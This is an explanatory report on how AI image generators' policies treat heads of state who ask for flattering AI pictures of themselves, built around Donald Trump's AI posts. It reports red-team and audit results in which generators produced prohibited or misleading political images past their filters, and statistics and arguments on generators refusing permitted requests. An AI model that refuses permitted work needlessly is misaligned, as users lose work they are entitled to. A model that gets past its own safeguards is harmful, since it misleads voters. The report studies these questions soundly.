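# How AI image generators should handle a head of state who asks for flattering pictures of themselves

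## Heads of state and AI-made pictures of themselves

Presidents, prime ministers and their staff now publish AI-made pictures that show the leader as a king, a superhero or a holy figure. The companies that build image generators have to decide how their products should respond to requests for such pictures. A company can have its product treat the leader like any other customer, refuse to depict politicians at all, hold powerful people to a stricter standard, or make the picture and mark it as AI-made.

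Flattering portrayals of politicians are far older than AI. William Henry Harrison, who came from a wealthy Virginia family, won the American presidency in 1840 with the help of log cabins and hard cider, the symbols of a man of the people. AI mostly reduces the effort, since a leader who never fought in a war can now generate a picture of themselves as a war hero. In the Associated Press' *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*, from September 2025, the political historian Evan Cornog observes that past presidents had to have fought in a war before they could run as war heroes.

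An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits a picture from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. A picture that recognisably depicts a real person contains that person's likeness. A flattering picture shows someone as more handsome, heroic, powerful or holy than the facts support.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that a viewer could take for a genuine record of a real person or event. Journalists and scholars often stretch the word to cover any AI video of a politician, including clips that nobody would mistake for footage, but this report uses the narrower meaning. A softfake is AI-made media meant to make a politician more appealing, often with that politician's approval. One example is the chubby-cheeked cartoon of Prabowo Subianto in Indonesia's 2024 presidential campaign. A convincing fake photograph of a president comforting a child is both a deepfake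 and a softfake, while a drawing of the same president in a cape is only a softfake.

Most complaints about deepfakes concern people who never agreed to appear in them. A leader who asks for a picture of himself has agreed, so the remaining concern is how the picture affects other people.

Most people use image generators through a company's website or app, where the company can check their requests. If one service refuses a request from a leader's office, the office can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. This limits what any single company's rule can achieve.

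### Who asks, and who can act

The request may come from the leader, the leader's staff or a supporter with no official role. Outsiders can rarely tell which in the case of Donald Trump, whose pictures reporters have followed most closely. Boak (2026) reports in *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* that Trump sometimes takes memes (pictures or clips that people copy and adapt online, usually as jokes) from conservative supporters, and that government staff sometimes produce them as official messaging. A candidate whom Trump had backed made one surreal video in this style, which Smith (2026) describes in *Trump's "hero image" includes lions, camels and motorcycles* as part of a growing archive of idealised AI imagery of the president.

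Trump's executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts of posts, some of them repurposed from other accounts. *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), a Financial Times analysis carried by The Irish Times, cites the Wall Street Journal for this detail. Staff who prepare such material may be trying to please the president as much as the public. *Trump Living in Alternate World of AI Slop, Insiders Say* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders describe him as living in an alternate reality of fawning press coverage and "AI slop", a rude term for mass-produced AI content.

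Donald Trump routinely reposts other people's content. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) classified all 2,249 posts that his account on Truth Social, his own social network, published from January to April 2026. Just under a quarter were reshares of other people's social media posts. He regularly posts videos from X without attribution, sometimes adding a screenshot of the original a moment later. The White House told NPR that staff publish some of the posts.

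The generator used to make a given picture is also usually unknown. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), an analysis for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that some of the AI posts were reposts and that it was unclear who had made others. According to Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026), Trump tried to dodge the question when a reporter asked him in September 2026 how he uses AI himself.

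Three kinds of business can act on an AI-made picture. The model maker trains the generator and writes rules for its use. An app offers the model to the public, sometimes under a different brand. A platform hosts the finished picture. The model maker and the app can prevent a picture from being made. The platform can only label, limit or remove it afterwards, but it knows whose account posted the picture, which the other two often do not. One owner can hold several of these roles. For example, Elon Musk's companies make the Grok image generator and also run X, where the White House has an official account. Trump created Truth Social, so that platform is unlikely to restrain him.

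A rule about leaders is hard for a company to write because a leader can post a picture that someone else requested. Suppose a supporter with an ordinary account asks for a picture of the president as a warrior and posts it on X, and the president's account then copies it. No head of state has asked a generator for anything, so a rule based on who is asking would miss the picture. The company could instead base the rule on who appears in the picture, but that would also catch many requests from people who have nothing to do with the government.

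### The record of Donald Trump

In February 2025 Trump likened himself to a king in a post on Truth Social. Less than an hour later, the Associated Press reported, the White House account on X posted a picture of him in a crown. The picture imitated a Time magazine cover, with the headline "Long Live The King". After Pope Francis died that spring, Trump joked to reporters that he would like to be pope. About a week later, in early May, his account posted an AI picture of him in papal robes, and the White House reposted it. 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* counted at least seven AI-made or AI-altered items that the administration put out that weekend, including one of Trump as a muscular Star Wars warrior.

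Tuquero made the first careful tally of posts using AI in Trump's second term. Trump's Truth Social account had used AI in 36 posts between the inauguration in January and 23 October 2025. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised the image of Trump and his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three supported a policy message. The White House account on X had posted at least 14 more. In the same month, a New York Times review, *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025), counted at least 62 AI images or videos on the Truth Social account since late 2022.

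The newer Financial Times analysis found at least 75 AI-made posts between the start of 2026 and the third week of May, using a method that probably undercounts. The surge began in May, with 57 posts in the first three weeks, compared with eight in all of April, when he posted a picture of himself as a Jesus-like healer. Newsrooms count differently, so their totals do not form a single series, but the 18 posts from January through April average between four and five a month, close to the rate Tuquero found for 2025.

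Trump kept posting AI pictures of himself through the summer. On 27 June he shared one of himself as the Greek titan Atlas, carrying the globe on his shoulders and wearing a sash in the colours of the American flag. Lopez's *Trump Portrayed as Atlas in Latest AI-Generated Image* (2026) pointed out that six months earlier, the administration's own National Security Strategy had declared the Atlas era over. Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026) reported that he posted more than 40 AI pictures within a few hours on 26 July, including one of him standing on a captured Iranian oil tanker. That is more than Tuquero had found in nine months.

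On the Sunday of Labor Day weekend, in early September, the account published 37 posts, according to Forster (2026), *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree*. Posts by Trump and the White House that weekend showed him using the ring of the comic-book hero Green Lantern to raise a border wall and a row of factories, and looming in a hockey uniform over a cowering Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. Gizmodo's *Trump's Ten-Hour AI Social Media Bender Sparks Fresh Fears of Cognitive Decline* describes others from that Sunday, including one of Trump at the helm of a spaceship with explosions rising from the Earth behind him.

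Pictures that flatter one person often ridicule another, as the hockey picture does. Tuquero sorted each post into one category, but a picture that makes one man look mighty by making another look pathetic belongs in two. A company that wrote a rule only for flattering requests would find many of them hard to classify.

There is less evidence about other leaders. Boak recalls that Joe Biden's White House, facing constant questions about his age, came to embrace a meme of him with lasers for eyes. That meme did not require AI. In October 2025 the X account of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, flattered Trump with a picture of him wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal beside Netanyahu, and Trump shared it. Below the level of head of state, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, celebrated election wins in November 2025 with an apparent AI video of his party's leaders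 beating Republicans in a wrestling ring, according to an Agence France-Presse report in New India Abroad. In Burkina Faso, admirers of the military ruler Ibrahim Traoré circulate AI videos praising him.

### The White House's defence

The administration tells critics that the pictures are jokes and that it is entitled to make them. In July 2025 it posted on X, "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes," and nine days later, "The memes will continue." Trump said that somebody else had made the pope picture in fun and that Catholics had loved it. When an AI video showed him dropping excrement on protesters from a jet, House Speaker Mike Johnson called it satire. Supporters also say he exaggerates on purpose to provoke his critics, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump floods Truth Social with AI images targeting Iran*.

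Some outside experts accept part of this defence. Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, told Agence France-Presse that he sees campaigning through trolling more than an attempt to make anyone believe the scenes are real. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy programme MediaWise, called the material propaganda "on steroids" but said it is meant to push a political message, not to deceive, in remarks reprinted by Index on Censorship (2025). The defence therefore answers the charge of lying fairly well, at least for the cartoons. It doesn't answer the charge of glorification, because a picture can glorify a leader even when everybody knows it is fake. Todd Belt of George Washington University told AFP, in a report carried by the Malay Mail (2026), that Trump is flooding the information environment with images that make him look "large and in charge".

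The joke defence is weaker when a picture looks real. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest, altered so that she appeared to be crying. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, responded to criticism by saying that the memes would continue. David Rand of Cornell University said that calling the picture a meme seemed like an attempt to present it as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, when its purpose was much more ambiguous. Both remarks appear in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026). Such ambiguity is more dangerous in war. In August 2026 a post on Truth Social claimed that Kharg Island, through which Iran exports most of its oil, was being destroyed. A US official said that the night's strikes had not targeted the island, according to *'Natalie got confused'* (Raw Story, 2026).

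### Five test requests

A rule that sounds sensible for a cartoon may work poorly for a fake photograph, so it helps to test each position on the same five cases below. In each, the leader, or a staff member acting with the leader's approval, asks an image generator for a picture to publish on the leader's account.

1. A more handsome official portrait. Photographers have always retouched, and ordinary people ask the same of an app before they post a selfie, so the request tests whether a leader may have what everyone else gets. It also tests where retouching becomes concealment. Pictures of Trump's bruised hands led people to ask about his health in 2026, as Boak reports. An official portrait that smooths such things away touches a matter of public interest, which a private citizen's selfie does not.

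2. The leader as a superhero. Nobody will mistake the result for a record of a real event, so deception drops out and the flattery stands alone. Anyone who would refuse this request has to object to glorification as such. (A named hero such as Green Lantern would raise the separate matter of copyright; a plain cape and mask avoid it.)

3. The leader as a crowned king on a magazine cover. This is still plainly fiction to most viewers, but a crown on an elected president says something about the limits of his office, and his supporters and opponents will hear it differently. The request tests whether a joke about unlimited power changes when the person telling it already holds a good deal of power. The cover adds a smaller difficulty, since it borrows the standing of a publication that never ran it.

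4. The leader as Christ healing the sick. Trump's picture of April 2026 is the model. Believers neither asked for such a picture nor appear in it, and the request tests whether their objections should count. It also tests whether a claim to holiness differs in kind from a claim to strength.

5. A photorealistic flood rescue by the leader that never happened. Viewers could take this for a news photograph, which makes it a deepfake in the strict sense, and what it invents is a deed for which voters might reward him. The leader's consent settles whether his face may appear. It does nothing for the people who believe that the rescue took place.

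The closest real case to the invented flood rescue is harder to judge. In November 2026 Trump posted a story about helping the son of Markwayne Mullin, now his secretary of homeland security, after the boy's brain injury in 2020. Much of the story appears to be true, and Mullin has confirmed that Trump visited the boy in rehabilitation. But at least two of the attached pictures appear to be AI-made, according to *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment Over His AI Slop Fantasy* (Rosciglione, 2026). A reader who looked up the visit and found it confirmed might trust the pictures as a result.

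## What the image companies' rules say today

OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI publish rules for their image generators, but none has a rule about officials who praise themselves. Meta has no such rule in its terms for users who make AI pictures of themselves or in its rules for political advertising. A request from a leader's office therefore falls under general clauses about real people's likenesses, deception and political campaigns.

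### Consent

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A picture breaks this rule only if the person did not agree to it and viewers could mistake it for the real thing. The rule therefore allows a realistic picture that a president ordered, since he agreed to it, and a stranger's cartoon of him, since nobody would take it for a photograph.

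OpenAI is stricter about uploaded photographs. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated on 22 July 2025, forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. It also links to a form that public figures can use to ask not to appear in generated pictures. OpenAI created this opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment, according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an insider's account of the launch decisions in the newsletter Reservoir Samples. OpenAI wrote the policy page for its 4o generator, which newer models have since replaced, so some details may be out of date.

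Google's main policy, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bars impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A help page on how the company enforces the policy adds that Google's systems look for attempts to use a person's image without consent. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, an undated list of what the app should avoid producing, covers subjects such as violence, harassment and sexual material, but has no entry for politicians or other public figures.

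xAI, the company behind Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, users may not deceptively impersonate a real person or portray someone "in a false light". That phrase comes from American privacy law, which in many states lets people sue over a misleading and highly offensive portrayal of themselves. xAI lists it among violations of a person's privacy or publicity rights. A leader who ordered a false but flattering picture of himself would have nothing to complain about.

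Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 27 May, require anyone who edits an uploaded picture or makes a video to have permission from the people in it. Its undated *Community Guidelines* also prohibit pictures of real people that could be used to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. The guidelines classify "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" as offensive content. Midjourney seems to have written that clause to protect famous people from insult, but the wording could also cover a picture that glorifies a leader and angers other people.

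Most of these companies have to take the user's word about consent, but Meta checks the user's identity for one feature. Meta's *AI Disclosures*, dated 22 July 2024, describes a tool that lets people make "imagined photos" of themselves in different settings. Under verification terms updated on 31 July 2025, Meta compares the photos a user provides with live photos the user took during setup, to verify that both show the same person (Meta, 2025). A president could therefore use the feature, but an aide with official portraits could not, even with the president's approval.

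OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) describes how the company's video app, Sora, tried to block all public figures except those who had registered their own likeness. Under that rule, a head of state had to opt in to appear, whereas OpenAI's image generator depicts public figures unless they opt out. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

### Deception

A leader's consent to a picture does not exempt it from rules against deception, because those rules protect the people who see it. OpenAI's page on creating images prohibits using its tools to "defraud, scam, or mislead others", and it counts hiding the use of AI as misleading. Midjourney prohibits users from intentionally misleading recipients about the "nature or source" of a picture. xAI bars users from misleading others about their use of AI and from fabricating evidence "or other information". Google prohibits deceptive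 actions in general, as well as misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" made in order to deceive.

A generator can rarely apply such clauses with confidence, because they depend on what the user intends to do with the picture. The same picture of a president wading through floodwater could illustrate a film proposal, a poster for an emergency drill or a false news report. When the request arrives, the company does not know how the picture will be captioned. Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

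The rules that best fit the invented flood rescue come from advertising. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose a photorealistic AI picture made with another company's tools if it shows "a realistic event that allegedly occurred" but is not a true record of it. Since 1 June 2026, Meta has used automated detection in addition to advertisers' own disclosures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a similar disclosure rule in September 2023, according to The National (2023). Both rules require disclosure but don't forbid the picture. They apply to paid political advertising, so they don't cover a picture that a leader posts on his own account without paying to promote it.

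### Campaigning and official communication

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page from 2026, defines this as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The definition includes pictures and covers both direct and implied advocacy. The ban applies to every user, so a supporter who mass-produces pictures of a candidate breaks it, as a campaign office would.

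The help page does not mention official government communication, so it is unclear how the definition applies to it. If a president running for re-election has his press office generate heroic portraits, OpenAI could reasonably call them implied advocacy, because they show a candidate in a favourable light. If the constitution prevents the president from running again, as it does in Donald Trump's case, he is no longer a candidate for that office, and a heroic portrait of him promotes a party only indirectly. The rule could therefore allow one president's press office to generate a picture and forbid the other's from generating an identical one.

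The word "scaled" is also hard to apply. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a process that creates or adapts messages in bulk or distributes them automatically. A single portrait would hardly qualify. The more than 40 AI pictures that Trump posted within a few hours on 26 July might, if one office had generated them all for a campaign. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts count as scaled messaging. It lists creating campaign posts among its examples of prohibited uses, and its permitted examples, such as internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver, include no pictures for the public.

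A government could also ask for an exception. OpenAI's usage policies allow the company to exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case, after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. OpenAI gives national security and law enforcement work as an example. The policies neither offer nor rule out an exception for a leader's communications staff.

Midjourney's rule is shorter and broader. Users may not make pictures "for political campaigns, or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The rule sets no minimum scale, so a single picture can break it. But Midjourney doesn't define a political campaign. A portrait that a president publishes midway through a term may have no identifiable connection with an election, though it would be much harder to defend if it were published a week before the vote.

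Google's and xAI's policies have no clause on campaigning, so their users can make flattering pictures of a candidate as freely as pictures of anyone else, as long as the pictures aren't deceptive. Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative advertising tools in November 2023, as The National reported at the time. Meta's current disclosure rule refers to "third-party" AI tools, which is consistent with the bar still being in place but doesn't confirm it. The bar applied to advertisements, and official posts usually aren't paid advertisements.

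### Open-weight models

A leader's office that dislikes all these rules can run a model itself. One prominent option is Qwen-Image, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute the model to pass on the licence and keep copyright notices. It does not restrict what the pictures show, whom they depict or whether anyone uses them in an election. Its permission is also perpetual and irrevocable for users who follow the licence, so Alibaba could not later withdraw it from a government whose pictures it disliked. National laws on defamation, elections and AI labelling still apply.

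### How OpenAI checks a request

OpenAI describes its safeguards in unusual detail in its system cards, which set out a new model's risks and test results. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. Several safety layers stand between a request and the finished picture.

An aide might upload a photograph of the president and ask for a picture of him carrying a child out of a flooded house.

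1. A language model compares the written request with OpenAI's policies. If it detects a violation, the system refuses and the image model never receives the request.
2. If the request passes, a separate safety model examines the words and the uploaded photograph. It considers them together, because a harmless photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can combine into a malicious edit. It can stop the process before any picture exists.
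3. The same safety model inspects the finished picture. If the picture breaks the rules, the system withholds it from the aide.

These layers overlap, but each catches some violations that another misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) gives figures for the previous model. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them, or 87.3%. The prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and the other 27 would have reached the user.

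All the layers examine the content of the request. As OpenAI describes them, none determines who the user is, whether the president approved the picture or where it will appear. The system could recognise a president's face, but these checks would not show whether the request came from his press office or a teenager with a free account. A rule based on who is asking would need information these checks do not supply.

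### What the political figures mean

In the newer card's results for "Political" prompts, Sunburst produced a safe picture in 90.4% of cases. The safety layers blocked an unsafe picture in 9.2%, and an unsafe picture got through in 0.35%. Unsafe pictures got through in 0.71% of cases for Flare and 1.06% for the older Images 2.0.

OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations and warns that the results do not show how often its customers send such prompts, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use. The number of political prompts also appears to be small. The percentages would fit a set of 282 prompts, with Sunburst letting through one unsafe picture, Flare two and the older model three. With so few failures, chance could easily explain the difference, and OpenAI found no statistically significant change in the rate of unsafe pictures for any category.

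A safe picture also doesn't have to be the one the user wanted. OpenAI's Images 2.0 card explains that the model's thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, can turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. An aide who asked for a convincing news photograph might get an obvious illustration, and the test would count that as a success. The card doesn't define an unsafe political picture either. A flattering portrait that OpenAI considers harmless would count as safe however much it glorified the leader, so the 90.4% doesn't measure how the generator treats praise.

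NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, got a far less reassuring result when it tested OpenAI's new generator in October 2026. The generator illustrated false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). This does not refute OpenAI's figure, since NewsGuard used its own prompts and tested whether the generator would illustrate a falsehood, while OpenAI tested whether a picture broke its policies. NewsGuard's measure is probably more relevant to a voter who sees the picture.

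### What other generators do with politicians

In December 2025, NewsGuard tested Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, on 30 false claims that had recently spread online (Chomnalez and Rubinson, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). It made a convincing picture for all 30 at the first attempt. Nine of the prompts involved public figures, including Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, and the generator depicted them every time. It sometimes added realistic details that nobody had requested, such as the face of a real news presenter.

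The finding concerned one product in the weeks after its launch, and Google has since made a newer model, Nano Banana 2, the default in its Gemini app. Paying subscribers can still use Nano Banana Pro to redo a picture, according to Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. The page recommends Nano Banana 2 for picturing oneself in different scenes and for making memes, which is similar to the work of a leader's social media team. Google's current written policy predates the audit and has no clause against depicting politicians.

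Later tests show little sign of a general tightening. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, studied election disinformation from February to August 2026 and ran more tests in October. In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated their spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Google may have changed how Nano Banana Pro treats politicians in the meantime, but its published rules give no reason to think so.

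Grok appears to be at least as permissive. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok allowed anything, OpenAI's 4o generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restrictive. In February 2026 NewsGuard asked three generators for pictures of five politicians with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok Imagine made them for all five, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026). None of the five had any reason to consent, so xAI's written ban on showing people in a false light did little to limit what Grok Imagine produced.

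OpenAI's stricter consent rule has also failed publicly. In early December 2026, realistic pictures of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread across several social networks. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reported that they contained an invisible watermark showing they were made with OpenAI's tools. The likeness clause exists to prevent pictures like these, and Trump is among the most recognisable people alive. Flattering fakes attract fewer complaints than humiliating ones, so a generator that cannot reliably stop humiliating fakes of a president is unlikely to stop flattering ones.

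Midjourney has a record of stricter enforcement, having blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Trump before the 2024 election. Its current rules contain no permanent ban of that kind. The company warns that a request may break the rules even if the automatic filter lets it through, and that it may punish violations of the "spirit" of its guidelines. This gives its moderators a great deal of discretion and makes it hard for a leader's staff to predict what they are allowed to do.

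### The rules applied to the five test requests

The table shows how the written rules apply to the five requests from the first section. It assumes that the leader has approved the picture, that no election campaign is under way and that the post will not mention AI. It leaves out the rules against infringing intellectual property, which OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI all have. A real magazine could use those rules to object to the picture of the crowned king.

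| Rules | More handsome portrait | Superhero | Crowned king | Christ healing the sick | Invented flood rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Barred |
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if meant to deceive |
| Midjourney | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Barred if meant to deceive |
| xAI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if passed off as real |
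| Meta | Allowed if the leader verifies his own face | Allowed if the leader verifies his own face | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; a paid political advertisement needs a disclosure |
| Qwen-Image licence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An approaching election would change some entries in the table. Midjourney would bar all five pictures if the leader wanted them for his campaign. OpenAI would bar them if the leader were a candidate and his staff produced them in large numbers. The entries for Google, xAI and Qwen-Image would stay the same.

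It is unclear whether OpenAI allows a picture of the leader as Christ, because its documents are not quite consistent. The usage policies have no clause on religion, but the Images 2.5 card lists religious figures and religious satire among the subjects that its safeguards should cover. Midjourney bans content that people may see as derogatory to a community, and believers could plausibly invoke that ban against the picture. It is also unclear whether Midjourney allows a picture of the leader as a crowned king, since it might count as an inflammatory picture of a public figure.

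The entries for the more handsome portrait assume ordinary retouching. If the edit hid signs of illness, OpenAI's ban on misleading others could apply despite the leader's consent. To enforce the ban, a generator would need evidence that, for example, a bruise on the leader's hand mattered to voters and that the retouched picture was meant for an official website rather than a birthday card.

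## The case for serving a head of state like any other user

A company could ignore the leader's office and judge the request by the same rules it applies to every other customer. OpenAI's current rules mostly work this way, although the company used to prohibit images of politicians.

### How OpenAI came to allow public figures

OpenAI's early image generators, the DALL·E series, became stricter before the company relaxed its rules. At first DALL·E rejected only requests for prominent political figures. OpenAI later extended the block to all public figures, including celebrities, according to *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a post on its user forum. The company was starting to let users share realistic AI-made faces on social media and wanted to reduce the risk of deceptive pictures.

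OpenAI reversed the policy on 25 March 2025, when it launched its 4o image generator. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the generator could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. The company called this approach more fine-grained than the old block and hoped it would help with educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the reasoning that week in Reservoir Samples. She wrote that employees of AI labs should not act as "arbiters" of what other people may make. In her experience, users of a new product always found good uses that its makers had not imagined. Broad restrictions feel safe, she argued, partly because nobody sees the pictures that never get made. She also thought that small pleasures, such as a better meme, should not have to be justified against a hypothetical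 worst case. When a request seemed offensive, her team asked whether their discomfort reflected personal opinion or a real risk of harm.

Jang wanted the rules to apply "fairly and equally to everyone, regardless of their 'status'". She was writing about the people who appear in pictures, not the people who request them, but a company that doesn't want to decide who is important enough for special protection has a similar reason to serve a head of state like any other user.

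The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI had other motives too. Its competitor xAI was already more permissive, and AI companies were under political pressure to moderate less. These motives may explain the timing, but they don't show that Jang's argument is wrong.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, make the broader argument that refusing lawful requests shapes public debate as well as the individual conversation. They accept that companies need some restrictions, but want them to be clear and proportionate. They gave eight text models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each and found that refusals had become less common since 2024. Seven of the eight complied more often with requests for abstract arguments than for social media posts, which are closer to what a leader's staff would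 want. They did not test image generators.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects people who express themselves through AI just as it protects people who use a printing press. In FIRE's view, a person who commits fraud is liable for it, whatever tool they used. On that reasoning, a leader who publishes a deceptive picture is to blame for it, not the company that made the generator.

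### What refusals cost

OpenAI's tests of the 4o image generator show why a company might hesitate to add more refusals. The company hired outside red-teamers to try to make the system break its rules, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It ran the test first with only the checks that block a prompt or a finished picture, then again with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

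With the chat model's refusals added, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but the system refused 14.4% of requests that OpenAI's own rules allowed, up from 5.9%. A test with computer-written prompts showed the same pattern, with refusals of allowed requests rising from 10.1% to 17.0%.

Over-refusals rose much less on prompts that OpenAI wrote to resemble ordinary use, from 0.4% to 0.7%, although safety also improved only a tiny amount. The large increase in over-refusals therefore came from prompts that testers had designed to be difficult. A request for a picture of the president as Christ might be similarly difficult, but a request for a smarter portrait probably isn't.

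None of these tests measured what users would lose if an image generator banned pictures of politicians. They covered all kinds of forbidden content and counted a refusal as a mistake only if OpenAI's rules allowed the request. If OpenAI had banned pictures of presidents, refusing to draw one for a history teacher would still have counted as correct.

OpenAI has since replaced the 4o generator, so the figures no longer describe its product. It has kept its basic policy of allowing depictions of public figures but has put more weight on consent. In October 2025, after the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. objected to videos made with Sora, OpenAI said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). That principle strengthens a president's claim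 to order his own portrait, though it weakens the claim of a supporter who orders one without asking him.

### Consent

A head of state who requests a picture of themselves has consented to being depicted, so the picture doesn't raise the privacy complaint made against a feature Meta introduced in July 2026. That feature let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in an AI picture by tagging the account. Meta did not notify the people depicted, and anyone who objected had to opt out. The advocacy group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

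However, the leader can consent only for himself. When Trump posted a picture of himself looming over Mark Carney in a hockey uniform, his consent did not cover Carney. Likewise, if a picture of an invented flood rescue shows real people as the victims, their consent matters too.

A politician's absence from an opt-out list is also weak evidence of consent, because the politician may not know the list exists. The software developer Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to join OpenAI's list. Two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware that they could. This matters mainly when a supporter, rather than the leader, requests the picture.

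### Obvious fantasy

A picture that is plainly fantasy doesn't deceive anyone, so a rule against deception gives no reason to refuse it. Even some critics of OpenAI's change accept this. BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) criticized the company for making deepfakes easy, but made an exception for cartoon-style pictures of Trump announcing an AI project, because everyone knows how to interpret them. Its concern was with pictures that look like real photographs.

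One difficulty is that a leader's account can publish both cartoons and realistic fakes, so a follower who sees the president in a cape and then in a realistic rescue scene has to work out which one is a joke. The cartoons may even provide an excuse for the fake photograph, as with the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. This is a reason to refuse to make the fake photograph, but refusing to make the cartoons would not help the follower.

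Flattery might also work on people who know that a picture is fake, a possibility that a later section examines.

### The long history of flattering portraits

Rulers commissioned flattering portraits for centuries before AI. Jacques-Louis David painted Napoleon crossing the Alps on a rearing horse, although Napoleon actually rode a mule. If a painter could do this honourably, it seems odd to forbid a software company from doing something similar.

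FIRE and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, take a similar view of new media in general. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), opposing a California law on political deepfakes, they recall that people once feared the printing press, the telegraph, radio and television. They argue that politics will always involve "puffery, hyperbole, and charges of falsity". The legal scholar Eugene Volokh likewise told The Politic, in *Death by a Thousand Cuts in the AI Revolution*, that the problems AI causes are "nothing really new", since campaigns have long used deceptive material.

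Flattering portraits of rulers have long been normal, but that doesn't show they are harmless. Many of the rulers who commissioned them did not have to face voters, so their habits are a poor guide to what an elected president should do. The scale has also changed, since David needed months for a large canvas and a leader's staff can now generate dozens of pictures in an afternoon. An image company also sets a rule for millions of people, whereas a painter who agreed to work for Napoleon was deciding about only one client.

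### Treating users equally

Companies also have practical reasons not to rank their users. A company with a rule for heads of state would have to decide whether it also covered prime ministers, candidates, former presidents and the leader's family. It would then have to keep a list of these people up to date and decide what to do about a contested election or a military coup.

However, Jang's own policy made an exception for users under 18. OpenAI gave them stronger protections because it thought their age made a relevant difference. American law also treats public officials differently. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, they have had to meet a higher standard than private citizens when they sue critics for defamation. A stricter rule for a president could therefore be based on the powers of his office rather than on the idea that he is more important than other users.

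### What pictures reveal about a leader

Voters can benefit from knowing that a president wants to look like a king. If a company refuses to make the picture, they may lose some evidence of the president's vanity. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) when it described speech as a means of holding officials accountable to the people.

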